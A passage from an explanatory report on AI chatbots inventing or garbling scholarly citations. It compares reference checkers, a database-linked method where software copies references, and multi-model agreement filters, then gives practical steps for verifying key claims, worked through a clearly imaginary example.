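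The other checkers wrongly flagged far more sound references, with GPT-5.2 flagging 48% and GPTZero's tool 47%. In an easier test, where the references came from tidy database records, GPT-5.2 had flagged none of the 3,586 sound ones. Shi and colleagues also found that general chatbots didn't reliably search when told to, so asking one whether a reference is real may produce only another guess.

*CiteCheck* (2026) describes a similar checker, which retrieves scholarly records and uses a language model to check whether they match the reference. Both systems look for fabricated references and bibliographic errors, but neither tests whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it.

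Another approach is to stop the model from writing references. In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, Szeider (2026) connected Claude Sonnet 4.5 to DBLP, a database of more than six million computer science publications. The model searches the database and chooses a record. Software then copies the reference straight from DBLP into a file, so the model can't change a name or make up a page number.

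Szeider tested this with 104 vague descriptions, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and repeated the test three times.

| Method | Fully correct | Wrong paper | Not found | Incomplete | Wrong details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 28.2% | 18.6% | 30.1% | 16.4% | 6.7% |
| DBLP search, model writes the reference | 47.1% | 15.1% | 1.3% | 36.5% | 0% |
| DBLP search, software copies the reference | 82.7% | 15.7% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |

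With web search alone, the model sometimes changed an unfamiliar name to a more common one, such as "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad". Searching DBLP removed such errors even when the model wrote the reference itself, but the model often left out details such as the DOI. Copying the reference directly from DBLP fixed these omissions.

The model still chose the wrong paper about as often, largely because some descriptions fitted several papers. In ordinary use, it could ask the user which one they meant. The test also favored DBLP because every paper in the test came from that database. A model looking for a medical trial or a government report would need a different database.

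### Works that several models name

Naser suggests asking several models the same question and keeping only the works that more than one of them names, which requires no database. Of the titles that only one of the ten models gave, 16.5% matched a real paper, compared with 87.4% of titles that two models gave and 95.6% of titles that three or more gave.

Asking one model the same question three times also helped. Titles it gave at least twice were real 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for titles it gave once. This is probably because a model cites a well-known paper in much the same form each time, while the papers it makes up vary.

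Depending on the model, between 43% and 89% of citations matched a real paper, so the filter improves on a single model's whole list by much less than the 5.8-fold that Naser claims over trusting a single model. Naser's figure compares 95.6% with 16.5%, but the 16.5% covers only works that no other model named.

The 95.6% may also be too high if it includes requests to choose papers from a supplied list, because several models would often choose the same real papers. Agreement is weaker evidence when the models are closely related, such as GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which named many more of the same works than most pairs did.

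The filter's main drawback is that it favors famous papers. Even before filtering, the real papers each model named had a median of about 360 to 1,130 citations, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in the same fields. Requiring agreement probably strengthens this bias, so the filter is least useful for recent work and obscure subjects, where models invent the most references.

### What to check when time is short

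A few random checks can easily miss a problem. If 30% of a report's citations are bad, checking three at random will find at least one bad citation about 66% of the time:

$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 0.66$$

If 10% are bad, the chance is only 27%. A reader with time for three checks should therefore choose the claims that matter most:

1. **Start with the claim that would change your decision if it were false.** If several qualify, begin with exact numbers, quotations, statements about cause and effect, and claims that rest on a single source.
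2. **Find the source without the chatbot's help.** Open the link or search for the exact title in a library index or on the publisher's site. A Google Scholar entry with no document behind it is not enough. A wrong year is a minor error if the work is clearly the same one.
3. **Find the passage behind the claim.** Search the document for the number or an unusual word, then read the surrounding text. Check who or what the passage is about, what the comparison is, which way the result goes and how certain the source is.
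4. **Correct or drop a claim that fails.** Then check anything else in the summary that depends on it.

The imaginary sentence at the start of this report cites Marsh and Oyelaran (2021) for the finding that adults who walked 8,000 steps a day had 40% fewer strokes than adults who walked 4,000. Suppose it appears in a summary that also says walking is good for the heart and that step counters are popular. A reader deciding whether to aim for 8,000 steps should check the stroke claim first, because the other two would hardly affect the decision.

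A search for the title finds the article, dated 2019. The citation gives the wrong year, but its title, authors and journal match. A search of the text for "40%" finds a result for women only. The figure for all adults is 14%. According to the article, the researchers observed people's habits and did not assign step counts, so healthier people may simply have walked more.

The reader can keep the source but should correct the year and rewrite the claim: adults who walked 8,000 steps a day had 14% fewer strokes, though walking may not have been the cause.
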